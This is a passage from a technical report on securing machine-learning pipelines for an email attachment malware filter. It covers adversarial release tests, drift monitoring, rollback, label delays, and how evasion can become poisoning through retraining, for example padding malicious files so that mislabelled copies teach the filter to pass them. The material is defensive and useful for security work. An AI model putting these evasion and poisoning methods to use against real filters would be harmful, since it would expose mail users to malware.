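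*secml-malware* (Demetrio and Biggio, 2021), a library of white-box and black-box attacks on Windows malware classifiers, is a suitable starting point for the test. The attacks modify a program in ways designed to keep it working. A team would still need to add attacks for documents and archives, which a library for Windows programs doesn't cover.

The test must also run at the threshold the candidate would use in production, because lowering the threshold makes almost any filter look harder to evade. It also causes more false alarms.

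### A cheap test and a full one

When a pipeline retrains a model every night, experts don't have time to attack each version. The pipeline can run a short attack on every candidate and save the full evaluation for major releases.

For a gradient attack, the main cost is the number of times the computer runs the model forwards and then backwards to get a gradient:

inputs × steps × restarts = 10,000 × 20 × 5 = 1,000,000 passes.

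The test's roughly 1,000,000 passes would take about 17 minutes at an illustrative rate of 1,000 a second. Training the filter on 200,000 files ten times over would take 2,000,000 passes, so the test would add about half as much computing as training uses. The team can reduce this by dropping an input as soon as one run fools the model. If the first run succeeds on half the inputs and later runs find nothing new, the test needs only 600,000 passes.

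The nightly test can be far smaller. Attacking 500 malicious files with 20 steps and no restarts takes 10,000 passes, a hundredth of the number in the full test. In the central example, the standard error of the difference between 70% and 40% would be at most about three percentage points, so the test would clearly detect a 30-point drop. It could miss a three-point drop, and a model with masked gradients could pass the test easily.

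The full evaluation therefore needs more files and several attacks, including an adaptive one and one that doesn't use gradients. It makes sense to run it whenever the team changes the model's design, features or defences. The team should also run it after a set number of routine updates, because small changes can add up.

Talluri proposes a screening method that takes even less computation than a short attack. His AUTO-ART software calculates an index from how a model separates the classes internally, which is about 30 times faster than running attacks. The Kendall correlation between the index's ranking of models and AutoAttack's is at least 0.81. At that value, about one pair of models in ten is ranked in the wrong order, and two candidates from consecutive nights are likely to be hard to rank. The index's developers also tested it only on convolutional networks, a common type of image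 classifier. The index may help in choosing which candidates to attack first, but it can't replace the attack.

Testing altered files requires both filter scans and time on isolated machines. With 1,000 malicious files and 100 queries each, the filter must run 100,000 scans. If 300 altered files get through and each needs two minutes in an isolated machine to show that it still works, the check takes ten hours on one machine or half an hour on 20.

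Research evaluations can be much larger than a release gate needs to be. *REPLICANT* (2026) reports 379,680 attack evaluations of malware classifiers, covering ten attacks and many combinations of models, features and training periods. Success rates against the same classifier differed between attacks, so the result of a gate that uses only one attack depends on the choice of attack as well as on the classifier's robustness.

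### Setting the pass mark

The non-inferiority rule, which limits the drop a team will accept, also works for robust recall. The team starts with the same malicious files for both models but must run the attack separately against each, because files altered to evade the incumbent may not evade the candidate.

Suppose the limit is two percentage points and the models are equally robust but disagree on 10% of the attacked files. The test then needs about 1,500 malicious files to give the candidate an 80% chance of passing. That is too many for some nightly tests, which can use a looser limit, such as ten points, to catch a large drop in robustness.

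A relative limit alone allows slow decline. If each monthly release loses two points, robust recall falls from 70% to 46% in a year without any release breaking the rule. A fixed minimum of, say, 65% prevents this. A minimum alone would also be a poor rule, because it would let a model with 66% robust recall replace one with 85%. No formula gives the right minimum, but the team can use the break-even calculation to find how much evasion it would have to expect before a stricter limit was worth the loss of ordinary recall.

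The choice of measure also matters. *Trustworthy Data- and ML-Ops for Intelligent Transportation Systems and Logistics* (2026) lists the attack success rate, the share of attacks that fool the model, among widely used measures. If testers attack only files that the filter originally caught, the rate is 25/95 (26%) for the incumbent and 56/96 (58%) for the candidate. But a filter that caught only 50% of unaltered files and 45% of altered ones would have a rate of just 10% and look much safer than either. A limit on robust recall avoids this problem because it also counts the files that get through unaltered.

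If the team runs several attacks, the gate should use the worst result, because an average can hide a serious weakness. Talluri found a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness when he tested leading image models against several kinds of change.

Even an update that makes a classifier more robust overall can leave some previously safe inputs vulnerable. When Angioni and colleagues replaced robust image classifiers with more robust ones, roughly 2% to 6% of images became vulnerable. In one update, accuracy under attack rose from 59.4% to 63.3%. Of the 2,000 test images, 178 became resistant and 99 lost their resistance. A training method designed to prevent such losses reduced them only to 93. As with ordinary errors, a release gate can't forbid every new failure, but the team can check whether the failures are concentrated in one slice of the data, such as spreadsheets.

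### Overfitting to the gate

If developers see the result of the same attack every night, they will learn how to pass it. They may train on its examples, or try many settings and keep the one that scores best. Measured robustness then rises faster than real robustness, just as repeatedly using a test set makes ordinary accuracy look better than it is.

One remedy is to keep a second attack away from the developers and use it only before major releases. In this illustrative case, the second attack reveals the problem:

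| Release | Robust recall, nightly attack | Robust recall, attack kept from developers |
|---|---|---|
| January | 70% | 66% |
| April | 77% | 67% |
| July | 85% | 63% |

By July, a gate that used only the nightly attack would show a 15-point gain for a filter that had become slightly easier to evade. The second attack also becomes a less reliable test if the team bases decisions on its results often enough, so the testers will eventually need to replace it.

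A stored collection of altered files is an even weaker test. Scanning the same files again for each candidate takes little compute, and it is a good way to check that an old evasion hasn't come back. But the files were hard for the model used to create them, and may be easier for a newer one. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) describes a collection chosen mainly for how well its files evaded a classifier from 2018. The paper reports that this classifier was much easier to evade than modern ones, and that none of the generators tested seemed able to beat advanced classifiers within reasonable limits of time and file size. Blocking the whole collection is therefore very weak evidence that a new filter is robust. The altered programs also weren't checked to see whether they still worked.

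### Keeping the results and repeating the test

The model registry should store attack results alongside the ordinary test results. A year later, the team can't interpret a figure of 70% unless the registry also records the attack, its settings, the files tested and the threshold. The altered files that evaded the filter need stricter protection than the rest of the record because some are working malware that the live filter is known to miss.

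Comparing two models requires running the same version of the attack on both, because results from an older, weaker version aren't comparable with new ones. Suppose the incumbent scored 70% against last year's attack, and the candidate scores 60% against a better one. The candidate seems worse, but if the incumbent scores only 52% against the new attack, the candidate is eight points better.

The team should also retest the live model when someone publishes a stronger attack or analysts find a real evasion. There is no release to block in that case, so the plan has to name a person who can decide whether to restore an older model, retrain or accept the risk for now.

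### When the testing tool is no longer maintained

Most teams will use existing attack software, which may not have an active maintainer. Owotogbe and colleagues examined 28 open-source tools for testing robustness. As of 21 January 2026, they classed five as active, 22 as inactive (no change to the main code branch for 180 days) and one as archived (made read-only by its owner).

The 27 tools that weren't archived stayed active for an estimated median of 40.63 months, or about 3.4 years. This estimate allows for the five tools that were still active. The estimated chance of a tool still being active was 92% after one year and 30% after five. CleverHans, a well-known library of attacks, was inactive despite having more than 6,400 stars on GitHub.

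A tool can still work after its developers stop updating it. An attack that beat a model in 2020 still beats that model, and a small, finished library may need no changes. Under the 180-day rule, such a library looks the same as an abandoned one. A team can also keep an old tool running by storing it with the exact versions of the software it depends on.

The tool may still fail to work with a new version of the machine-learning framework, its security flaws may go unfixed, and it won't include newer attacks. A tool that runs normally but attacks badly is worse than one that crashes, because the problem is harder to notice. This could happen if the new framework scales pixel values from 0 to 1 and the tool is written for 0 to 255. The attack then makes changes of the wrong size, and the model may appear to resist it.

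A control test can catch this. Before each evaluation, the team attacks an old, unprotected model known to fail almost every time. If that model scores 60%, the attack tool is broken and the candidate's result is invalid. Owotogbe and colleagues also recommend recording the tool's exact version, its maintenance status, the date of that information and the framework versions it supports.

### A prototype that retrains after an attack

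Bouras and colleagues automated a later step, responding when a deployed model's accuracy falls. Their May 2026 prototype uses Kubeflow, an open-source platform for building and running models on Kubernetes, which many organisations use to manage software across groups of machines.

A user uploads a trusted dataset. Kubeflow trains a classifier on it and stores the model together with its accuracy on clean data. After deployment, the system compares accuracy on incoming data with the stored figure. If accuracy has fallen by more than 5%, the system starts adversarial training from the existing model. This training makes 20 passes through the data and uses 20-step PGD to create the adversarial examples.

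The attacker in their scenario is an insider who can copy the model from storage. The insider uses FGSM, the one-step attack, to make altered inputs and uploads them to the dataset registry. Bouras and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and measured accuracy before and after retraining:

| Attack budget ε | Under attack, before retraining | Budget used in retraining | After retraining, examples made on the old model | After retraining, white-box attack | After retraining, clean digits |
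|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 64.36% | 0.10 | 91.77% | 89.66% | 99.37% |
| 0.15 | 64.36% | 0.15 | 94.56% | 92.42% | 99.18% |
| 0.15 | 64.36% | 0.20 | 95.09% | 92.66% | 98.96% |
| 0.20 | 48.36% | 0.15 | 90.98% | 87.36% | 99.22% |
| 0.20 | 48.36% | 0.20 | 92.86% | 88.57% | 98.96% |
| 0.20 | 48.36% | 0.25 | 92.84% | 88.47% | 98.74% |
| 0.25 | 33.43% | 0.20 | 88.15% | 83.01% | 99.00% |
| 0.25 | 33.43% | 0.25 | 89.40% | 83.27% | 98.83% |
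| 0.25 | 33.43% | 0.30 | 89.81% | 82.22% | 98.55% |

At a budget of 0.25, the attack cut accuracy to 33.43%. Retraining with the same budget raised it to 83.27% against a white-box attack on the new model, and accuracy on clean digits was still 98.83%. Bouras and colleagues conclude that the training budget should match or slightly exceed the attacker's. Their figures support this best where the training budget was too small, but otherwise the differences are often tiny. Against the strongest white-box attack, results for the three training budgets were within about one percentage point of each other.

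The recovery figures are probably too optimistic, because Bouras and colleagues tested the retrained model only with the one-step attack. Handwritten digits are also much easier to protect than photographs or files.

The bigger problem with the design as a safeguard is that it reacts after release, when altered inputs have already fooled the live model. It also needs correct labels for incoming data to calculate accuracy, and for a malware filter these may take weeks to arrive.

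An attacker can easily stay below the trigger. If the original model scores about 99% on clean digits, an attacker using the strongest setting could alter 7% of them without lowering overall accuracy by five points. The trigger would never work for the attachment filter, because missing every malicious file would lower its accuracy by less than 0.1 points. Ordinary drift could also lower accuracy by more than 5% and start adversarial training when nobody had attacked.

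The prototype shows that a standard platform can run adversarial training as an automatic job. The same platform could run an attack on each candidate model before release, so that a model that does badly can be held back before it causes harm.

### Defences that interfere with each other

When a team finds its model easy to evade and adds a defence, the model may already have others, such as protection against poisoning or a watermark that identifies a stolen copy. *Landseer* (Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for testing what happens when such techniques are combined.

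The study began with 35 published techniques. Eleven had no public code, and four were designed for tabular data, while the system handled images. Six of the remaining 20 failed to run because of bugs, which left 14 that could be replicated. The main experiments used 11 of these in about 700 combinations.

Many combinations of techniques affected performance, and the effect depended on the stage at which the team applied each technique. Adversarial training conflicted with removing backdoors from the finished model, but when the team combined it with removing suspicious records before training, both protections improved. Order sometimes mattered too. In pipelines that also included adversarial training, the watermark was stronger when outlier removal came first.

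These results come from one set of small photographs, CIFAR-10, and one small network. Sharma and colleagues also contradicted earlier work on three pairs of techniques, though in at least some of these cases the studies had used different versions of the techniques or had only predicted the result. A general table of compatible defences would therefore be unreliable. The release test has to attack the complete model with every defence in place, and the team should repeat it after adding any feature, even one unrelated to evasion, such as a watermark.

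Some defences conflict because of how they work. Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems*, describe an example in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model without pooling their raw data. Secure aggregation protects privacy by hiding each device's contribution, which also makes it harder to spot a device sending poisoned updates.

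### What secure-MLOps surveys propose

Dang and colleagues want promotion gates to require "attack-aware validation" before deployment, and the tests to be repeated later. They also want the team to document its threat model, the attacks it ran, the known limits of its defences and its plan for rolling back to an older model. *Towards Secure MLOps* describes a gate that combines automatic evaluation with manual review against robustness and security standards.

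A release gate should measure how well a model resists attacks rather than check that the team has used an approved defence. The second survey's list of ways to harden a model includes gradient masking, which mostly just makes the model look robust in tests, and defensive distillation, which Carlini and Wagner defeated years ago. A team could use both, satisfy a checklist and still release a filter that is easy to evade.

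*SecMLOps* (2026) argues that isolated measures and fixes after deployment aren't enough, and that teams need to build in security throughout development. This is reasonable, but too general to show engineers where to put an attack test. *Architecturally Significant MLOps Guidelines for ML Model Integration and Deployment* (2026), a review of practitioners' advice, recommends automatic quality checks on the model and a model registry between the training and deployment pipelines, which suggests a practical place for the test. Teams could test each candidate in the registry and record the result there, and the deployment system could refuse any version that hasn't passed.

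The broadest review, *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026), examines 44 studies, some of which turn policies into rules that software can enforce. One study proposes a gate that "fails closed", meaning that it blocks a model's release if the required evidence is missing. Another requires human approval for high-risk models and a lighter process for low-risk ones. Two include tests of resistance to attack before deployment.

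If the attack software crashes as a new malware campaign begins, a gate that fails closed will block the update that would catch the malware. The team therefore needs a way to override the gate, with a named person responsible and a deadline for completing the missing test. Nirujan and colleagues found many designs and prototypes but fewer demonstrations of long-term use in production, so there is little evidence on how often such gates stop a bad release or delay a good one.

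## Staged release, monitoring and retraining

A release gate can test a candidate model only on files the team already has. A careful team therefore releases a new model to live mail in stages and keeps measuring its behaviour after the full release.

### Shadow deployment

Because only the incumbent's decisions take effect in a shadow deployment, the candidate's mistakes don't reach users, and the team can compare the two models on a full day's mail. Here is an illustrative result for the attachment filter:

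| | Candidate flags | Candidate passes |
|---|---|---|
| **Incumbent flags** | 1,699 | 250 |
| **Incumbent passes** | 300 | 997,751 |

Analysts need to label only the 550 files on which the models disagree. Suppose they find 30 malicious files among the 300 that only the candidate flags, and 15 among the 250 that only the incumbent flags. The candidate then caught 15 more malicious files that day and raised 35 more false alarms. The team still doesn't know either model's recall, because nobody has looked for malicious files that both models missed.

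Uber uses shadow tests for over 75% of its critical online uses of machine learning, according to its 2025 post *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety*. The fully automatic version of these tests mainly checks whether the candidate model's predictions have drifted. A change in predictions can be an improvement or a fault, so the team still needs some labels to tell which.

A shadow test can't show how people respond to the candidate's decisions. If the candidate would quarantine a customer's invoices, nobody complains, because the incumbent still delivers them. Attackers also have no reason yet to adapt to the candidate.

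### Canary releases and A/B tests

A canary release gives the candidate a small share of live traffic and uses the rest as a control. Google's engineering guide *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a faulty version that fails on 20% of requests but handles only 5% of traffic, so 1% of all requests fail. A 1% error rate across the whole service is easy to overlook, so the team has to calculate the rate separately for each version.

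A 5% canary of the attachment filter receives 50,000 files a day, of which about 50 are malicious. It should flag about 97 files a day, with a standard deviation of roughly 10 from chance. If the candidate had twice the usual false-positive rate, it would flag about 50 more, and the team would notice on the first day. If its recall were 85% instead of 95%, it would flag only five fewer, too small a drop to stand out from normal daily variation.

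Even if the team knows every label immediately, 50 malicious files are too few to measure recall precisely. At a recall of 95%, the 95% confidence interval is about ±6 percentage points. Narrowing it to ±1 point would take about 1,800 malicious files, or more than five weeks of canary traffic. A canary is therefore good for detecting crashes, slow responses and surges in false alarms, but a shadow test is better for comparing recall.

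Google advises comparing the canary with a control that runs at the same time. Comparing it with the previous day mixes the effect of the release with ordinary changes in traffic, especially between a weekend and a Monday. The measurements also need to cover only the time the canary has been running. If a canary runs for 30 minutes and the team looks at errors over the past hour, the team may blame the new version for errors that happened before the release.

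An article in Communications of the ACM explains that Google's canary software tests whether the canary is meaningfully worse than the control, not whether the service is healthy. If a new attack gets past both versions of the filter, the canary passes this comparison.

An A/B test also assigns users to two versions, but its main purpose is to measure the effect of a change rather than to limit damage. For the filter, the measured outcome might be how often people retrieve harmless files from quarantine. Detecting small effects requires many users. Uber engineers calculated that they needed about 18,000 users across both groups to be 90% confident that a rollout hadn't made a certain measure more than 3% worse.

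An A/B test is an inefficient way to compare the recall of two versions. If each version handles half the mail, each receives about 500 malicious files a day, and the interval around the difference in recall is about ±2.7 percentage points. A shadow test runs both models on all 1,000 files, so chance differences between two groups of files don't affect the comparison.

Checking results repeatedly during a rollout increases the risk of a false alarm. Uber tried a statistical test designed for repeated checks, but it raised false alarms just over 30% of the time. The test treated sessions as independent, although sessions from the same user tend to be alike. A version that accounted for this similarity reduced the rate to 5% under continuous monitoring.

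### Rollback

If a release goes wrong, rollback restores the previous version. Uber does this automatically when error rates, response times or processor use pass set limits. A filter that quickly labelled every file harmless would stay within all three limits, so the attachment filter also needs a limit on how far the number of flagged files can fall.

The rollback has to restore the threshold, the feature code and any supporting data along with the model. It can't undo the delivery of malicious files, so the team should also rescan recent attachments and remove any that the restored filter flags.

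An outage at Cloudflare (2025), a company that protects websites and delivers their content, shows what can happen without a staged release. Its Bot Management system uses a classifier to estimate whether each request to a website comes from a person or a program. The classifier depends on a file that lists its features, and Cloudflare sent a new version of this file to its whole network every few minutes to respond quickly to attackers.

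On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions filled this file with duplicate entries. The classifier used about 60 features and the software allowed 200, but the new file exceeded that limit and crashed the software, so visitors to many customers' sites saw error pages. An older version of the network software did not crash but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who used the score to block bots would have turned away real visitors.

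The first errors appeared at 11:28, and an automatic test detected them at 11:31, but finding and fixing the cause took about three hours. The network kept recovering and failing again, because the database produced good files at some times and bad ones at others. Cloudflare's status page, hosted elsewhere, also happened to go down, and engineers suspected an attack. They stopped sending out new files at 14:24 and restored an old one, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30.

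Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) reports that the company now releases such files gradually, with health checks and automatic rollback. If the software can't read a new file, it keeps using the old one. If there is no old one, it "fails open", letting traffic through without the check. For a website this may be better than an outage, but a mail filter that failed open would deliver unscanned attachments. Holding them until the filter recovers would be safer, though it would delay legitimate mail.

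Gradual release slows the response to a new attack. Suppose an update to the attachment filter would stop a campaign that sends 200 malicious files a day. A one-hour canary would let about eight through, which is worth accepting for a chance to catch a fault that could disable the whole filter.

### Measuring drift

Once the new model handles all the mail, there is no control group, so teams compare current data with older data to detect drift. A common measure, especially in credit scoring, is the population stability index (PSI). The team sorts records into groups and calculates

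PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a / e),

where e is a group's share of the older, reference data and a is its share of the current data. Suppose 90% of attachments used to be documents and 10% were archives, and the split is now 80% to 20%. Then

PSI = (0.8 − 0.9) × ln(0.8 / 0.9) + (0.2 − 0.1) × ln(0.2 / 0.1) = 0.012 + 0.069 = 0.081.

By one rule of thumb, a PSI of 0.25 or more indicates a substantial change, so this result would not raise an alert even though the share of archives has doubled. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) cites research showing that the limit should depend on the number of records and groups. If nothing has changed and the reference data are plentiful, the average PSI is roughly the number of groups minus one, divided by the number of current records. With ten groups, that is 0.18 for 50 records and 0.000009 for a million.

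Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured how often several detectors raised false alarms over 30 simulated days. Each day's records came from the same census data as the reference, so every alarm was false. The table compares PSI, using a limit of 0.2, with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test:

| Records per day | False-alarm days out of 30, PSI | False-alarm days out of 30, KS test |
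|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 29.0 | 0.2 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 250 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The two-sample KS test checks whether two sets of data could plausibly have come from the same source. It finds the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. If 30% of last month's files were smaller than 100 kilobytes and 42% of today's are, the gap is at least 12 percentage points. The test then calculates how likely a gap that large would be by chance.

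The KS results in Singh's study are surprisingly good. A test with a 5% error rate should raise about 1.5 false alarms per feature in 30 days, or about 21 across the 14 features in these data. Singh concludes that a stricter limit for multiple tests reduces false alarms, but the detailed counts are identical with and without it. The PSI results are more useful because they fit the formula's known weakness with small batches.

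### Harmful and harmless drift

Images and files have too many features to test one by one for drift. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared ways of reducing images to a few numbers before testing them. They used handwritten digits and small photographs, and altered the test set by adding noise to images, rotating them, removing some of one class or applying FGSM, the one-step attack. They varied the strength of the change, the share of images affected and the number of images available to the detector.

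The best method overall ran a separate KS test on the classifier's score for each class. Averaged over all the changes, it detected drift in 19% of trials with 10 images, 51% with 200 and 79% with 10,000. For the FGSM images alone, the rates were 53% with 200 images and 90% with 10,000. When a change affected only 10% of images, detection was harder, and the average rate was 66% even with 10,000 images. An attacker might alter a much smaller share of the files in the attachment filter's mail, such as 200 in a million, or 0.02%.

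A detected change may be harmless. In one test, Rabanser and colleagues divided photographs of objects by viewing angle. The detector correctly found that the two groups differed, but the classifier worked just as well on both. The standard training and test sets of handwritten digits also differed, partly because the sixes were drawn at slightly different angles.

To find out whether a change was harmful, they trained another model to distinguish old images from new ones. They then checked the classifier's answers on the images this model scored as most typical of the new data. This took 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than checking the whole sample, but someone still had to label those images.

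*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) points out that tests on individual features ignore the model's performance, so they can raise an alarm about a feature that hardly affects its decisions. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) add in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that the size of a fault is a poor guide to its effect. A short delay in updating one important feature may do much more damage than the loss of a whole group of columns.

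Newer methods are designed to raise an alarm only when a change makes the model worse. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, D3M. During training, the model's last layer learns a range of plausible settings instead of a single one. D3M draws many sets of answers from this range and records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the model's usual answers. In service, it raises an alarm if this rate is unusually high compared with held-out data from before release.

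One test of D3M used hospital records and a model that predicted whether a patient would die within 14 days. The patient data changed after 2018, but the model's performance hardly did, and D3M raised few alarms. When a model trained on patients aged 18 to 52 was applied to other age groups, its performance fell and D3M detected the change.

D3M was less reliable with small samples. With 20 heart-disease records from other hospitals, it detected the harmful change in 25% of trials on average, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points between runs. Detectron, an older method, detected it in 57% of trials but needs access to the training data after deployment. D3M also relies on disagreement between plausible versions of the model, so it could miss an attack that makes them all confidently give the same wrong answer.

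### Late and missing labels

Labels would show whether drift had done any harm, but they often arrive late. Leest and colleagues note that a bank may confirm fraud only after a customer disputes a payment, and that loan defaults can take months. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards institute NIST, draws on three workshops and a review of 87 papers. It lists the lack of good labelled data among the main barriers to monitoring whether a system still works.

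Suppose antivirus products take 30 days to recognise the malicious files the attachment filter missed. If the filter's recall fell from 95% to 76%, another 5,700 malicious files would get through before the first labels revealed the problem.

With only some of the labels, the team can still calculate a best and worst case, an approach that *Model Evaluation in the Dark* (2025) examines. Suppose analysts have labelled 1,500 of the day's 1,949 flagged files and found that 800 are malicious. Precision is then between 41% (800 / 1,949), if the other 449 files are all harmless, and 64% (1,249 / 1,949), if they are all malicious. For recall, the range is too wide to be useful, because nearly all of the 998,051 files that passed have no label.

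### Estimating accuracy without labels

Several methods estimate accuracy from unlabelled data. According to *Suitability Filter* (2025), many of the early ones start from the model's confidence. If the attachment filter is well calibrated on live mail, its scores for the flagged files add up to about 950, the number of malicious files among them. Its scores for the files that pass add up to about 50. The team can therefore estimate recall as 950 / (950 + 50), or 95%, without labels.

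This works only while the scores stay calibrated. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) warn in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* that deep networks are often overconfident, and that rare classes make the problem worse. Their method adjusts confidence separately for each class. But scores that were calibrated before release can still become miscalibrated when the data change.

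Another approach, importance weighting, uses older labelled records but gives more weight to those that resemble current ones. Suppose a model that predicts which customers will leave is right for 95% of long-standing customers and 80% of new ones. If new customers grow from 10% to 20% of all customers, the model's estimated accuracy falls from 93.5% to 92%. This calculation assumes that the model's accuracy within each group has not changed.

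Optimal transport instead assumes that the recorded data have changed but the outcomes haven't, so it matches each current record to an older labelled one and uses that record's label. This suits a fault in the data pipeline, such as a failed join between two tables that records active customers as inactive.

Leest and colleagues tested both methods on a model that predicts whether customers of a music-streaming service will leave. They simulated a real fall in customers' activity, a failed join and a mixture of the two. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1 score:

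| What changed | Assume no change in F1 | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well on one kind of change, but on the other kind and on the mixture it did worse than assuming that performance hadn't changed. A team therefore needs to know why the data changed before it can choose an estimate, and a drift alert doesn't provide that information. Leest and colleagues suggest using records from the data pipeline, such as whether each join succeeded, to separate the two causes.

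*Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) presents a method for estimating a model's performance as data changes gradually. The method links each batch of data to the next to carry forward information from the original labels, and people provide new labels where the estimate is most uncertain. An attack may not be gradual, since an attacker can switch to a new kind of file overnight.

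Evasion undermines all these estimates because the attacker makes malicious files resemble harmless ones. Suppose 200 of the day's 1,000 malicious files evade detection with scores of 0.01 each. They add only 2 to the expected number of missed files, so the confidence-based estimate of recall would still be about 94%, although true recall would have fallen to 76%. Importance weighting would treat the altered files like the older harmless files they resemble.

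A second, independent model can help monitor the deployed one. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) points out that methods relying only on the deployed model's outputs inherit its biases, which grow when the data changes. The paper's method combines those outputs with predictions from a large general-purpose model. This could reveal an evasion attack on the filter, unless the same altered files fool both models.

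### Why drift monitors can miss an attack

Drift monitors have a similar problem. If attackers alter 200 of the day's 1,000 malicious files and all 200 get through, the filter loses the 190 it would normally have caught. The number of flagged files falls from 1,949 to 1,759. The flagged share of all mail goes from 0.1949% to 0.1759%, and

PSI = (0.001759 − 0.001949) × ln(0.001759 / 0.001949) + (0.998241 − 0.998051) × ln(0.998241 / 0.998051) ≈ 0.00002.

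This is about ten thousand times smaller than the usual limit of 0.2. Even if the filter flagged only one file all day, the index would be about 0.015. PSI gives little weight to changes in a very small group, such as the flagged files, which matter most for this filter.

The number of flagged files is a better signal. If it varied only by chance, its standard deviation would be about 44, so a fall of 190 would be more than four standard deviations and would justify an alert that day. But the amount of real mail and malware changes with weekends, holidays and new campaigns. If the daily standard deviation is 15%, or about 290 files, a fall of 190 is within normal daily variation.

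Averaging over several weeks reduces the noise, but only if the variation is largely independent from day to day. With a daily standard deviation of 290, a 28-day average has a standard deviation of about 55, so a lasting fall of 190 would stand out. However, more than 5,000 extra malicious files would have got through by then.

The alert count can't be used to detect an attack that adds to the usual malware instead of replacing it. Suppose attackers send 200 altered files on top of the normal 1,000, and the filter misses all 200. It still flags 1,949 files, but its recall is now 950 / 1,200, or 79%.

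Monitoring smaller groups of files can help. If the filter normally receives only 100 disk images a day and all the altered files are disk images, the daily count of disk images triples. An attacker who hides malware in PDFs would cause no such jump.

### Watching queries and reviewing samples

An attacker who makes 100 attempts to disguise one program against the live filter may send 100 similar files, some of which the filter blocks. Software can detect this by grouping attachments by similarity and alerting an analyst when, for example, the filter blocks some members of a group and then passes a slightly different one. Grouping by account alone would miss an attacker who uses a new account for each attempt. Like query limits, this monitoring does nothing against offline testing.

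Ordinary businesses also send thousands of near-identical invoices, so similarity is only a reason to investigate. The logs should include each file's score, decision and model version, and enough information to find the file again. The provider has to decide how long it may keep customers' attachments.

Human review can find attacks that leave no such pattern, but purely random sampling is inefficient. If 240 of the 998,241 files that pass during the attack are malicious, a random sample of 1,000 has about a one-in-five chance of containing at least one. Analysts would need to check about 42,000 files, on average, to find ten.

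The team can sample more heavily where it expects mistakes. Suppose that on an ordinary day, 5,000 of the files that pass have scores just below the threshold, and they include 40 of the 50 malicious files that the filter missed. Reviewing 1,000 of these 5,000 files would find about eight malicious ones. Since the team reviewed one file in five, it would multiply eight by five to get an estimate of 40. But this sample would miss the altered files with scores of 0.01, so the team also needs to review some low-scoring files, perhaps those that behave suspiciously when opened on an isolated machine.

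### Responding to an evasion attack

When an analyst confirms an evasion, the quickest response is often a simple rule that blocks that file and close variants. The team can then search the logs for similar files and remove any still in customers' mailboxes. Rolling back to an older model helps only if the attack doesn't work on that model, so the team should test this first.

Lowering the threshold is also quick, but it can cause thousands more false alarms a day and still miss files with very low scores. Retraining takes longer and needs labelled examples of the attack. In the meantime, the team can add the confirmed files to its regression set so that later releases must block them.

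Somebody has to recognise the attack before any of this can happen. Rao and colleagues relay a warning that organisations may lack the expertise to identify attacks on AI systems. Engineers can also suspect an attack when there is none, as Cloudflare's did during an outage that the company had caused itself. An incident plan should therefore name the people who can check the data pipeline, examine suspicious files and order a rollback.

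### When to retrain

Uber retrains many of its models daily or weekly. Retraining only when a monitor raises an alert, as in the Kubeflow prototype, avoids unnecessary work, but an attack that the monitors miss won't trigger retraining.

Late labels limit the benefit of frequent retraining. If labels take 30 days to settle, the newest labelled files used by a filter retrained weekly are 30 to 37 days old. Retraining every night keeps them at 30 to 31 days old, only about three days newer on average.

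Retraining can also be the wrong response to drift. If a failed join records active customers as inactive, a retrained model learns from the faulty records and may make worse predictions once someone repairs the join. The team should check for faults in the pipeline first and retrain if the customers themselves have changed.

### Feedback loops

A model's decisions can affect which labels it later learns from. A bank that rejects a loan application never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid. If the bank retrains its model only on approved loans, the model learns little about the applicants it was wrong to reject. The bank could collect some of the missing labels by approving a small random share of the applicants the model would reject, but this would lead to some extra defaults.

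The pipeline can mislabel malicious files that pass the attachment filter. Suppose analysts check every flagged file, and the pipeline labels everything else harmless unless a user reports it. If users report one in five missed malicious files, the team learns about 10 of the 50 misses on an ordinary day. Measured recall is then 950 / 960, or 99%, instead of the true 95%. The other 40 malicious files enter the training data labelled "harmless".

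The error is larger during the evasion attack. The filter misses 240 malicious files, and users report 48 of them. The dashboard would show a modest decline, with measured recall at 760 / 808, or 94%, although true recall is only 76%.

Checking a sample of files that passed reduces this bias, and the team can use the sampling rates to correct the estimate. The team should also keep the label "nobody reported this" separate from "an analyst found this harmless", because merging them makes the data look far more reliable than they are.

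### Poisoning through retraining

The same loop can turn an evasion attack into a poisoning attack. Suppose that each day the 200 altered files all contain the same unusual padding, and users report 40 of them. The other 160 enter the training data labelled harmless. After 30 days, the pipeline has 4,800 examples that train the filter to associate the padding with harmless files. The attacker could then add the padding to other malware that the filter used to catch.

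An attacker can also do this without first evading the filter, by planting harmless files as in the earlier macro example. They could send files with the padding to accounts they control and mark as safe any that the filter flags. Cloudflare also uses models that learn from live traffic, which helps the models keep up with changing attacks but gives attackers some influence over the training data.

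One defence is to wait before training on new data. If antivirus products correctly identify 90% of the altered files within 30 days, only 20 a day enter the training data as harmless, instead of 160. However, waiting also delays the filter's training on genuine new attacks. A team can reduce this delay by adding files as soon as analysts confirm they are malicious, and holding back those that merely seem harmless.

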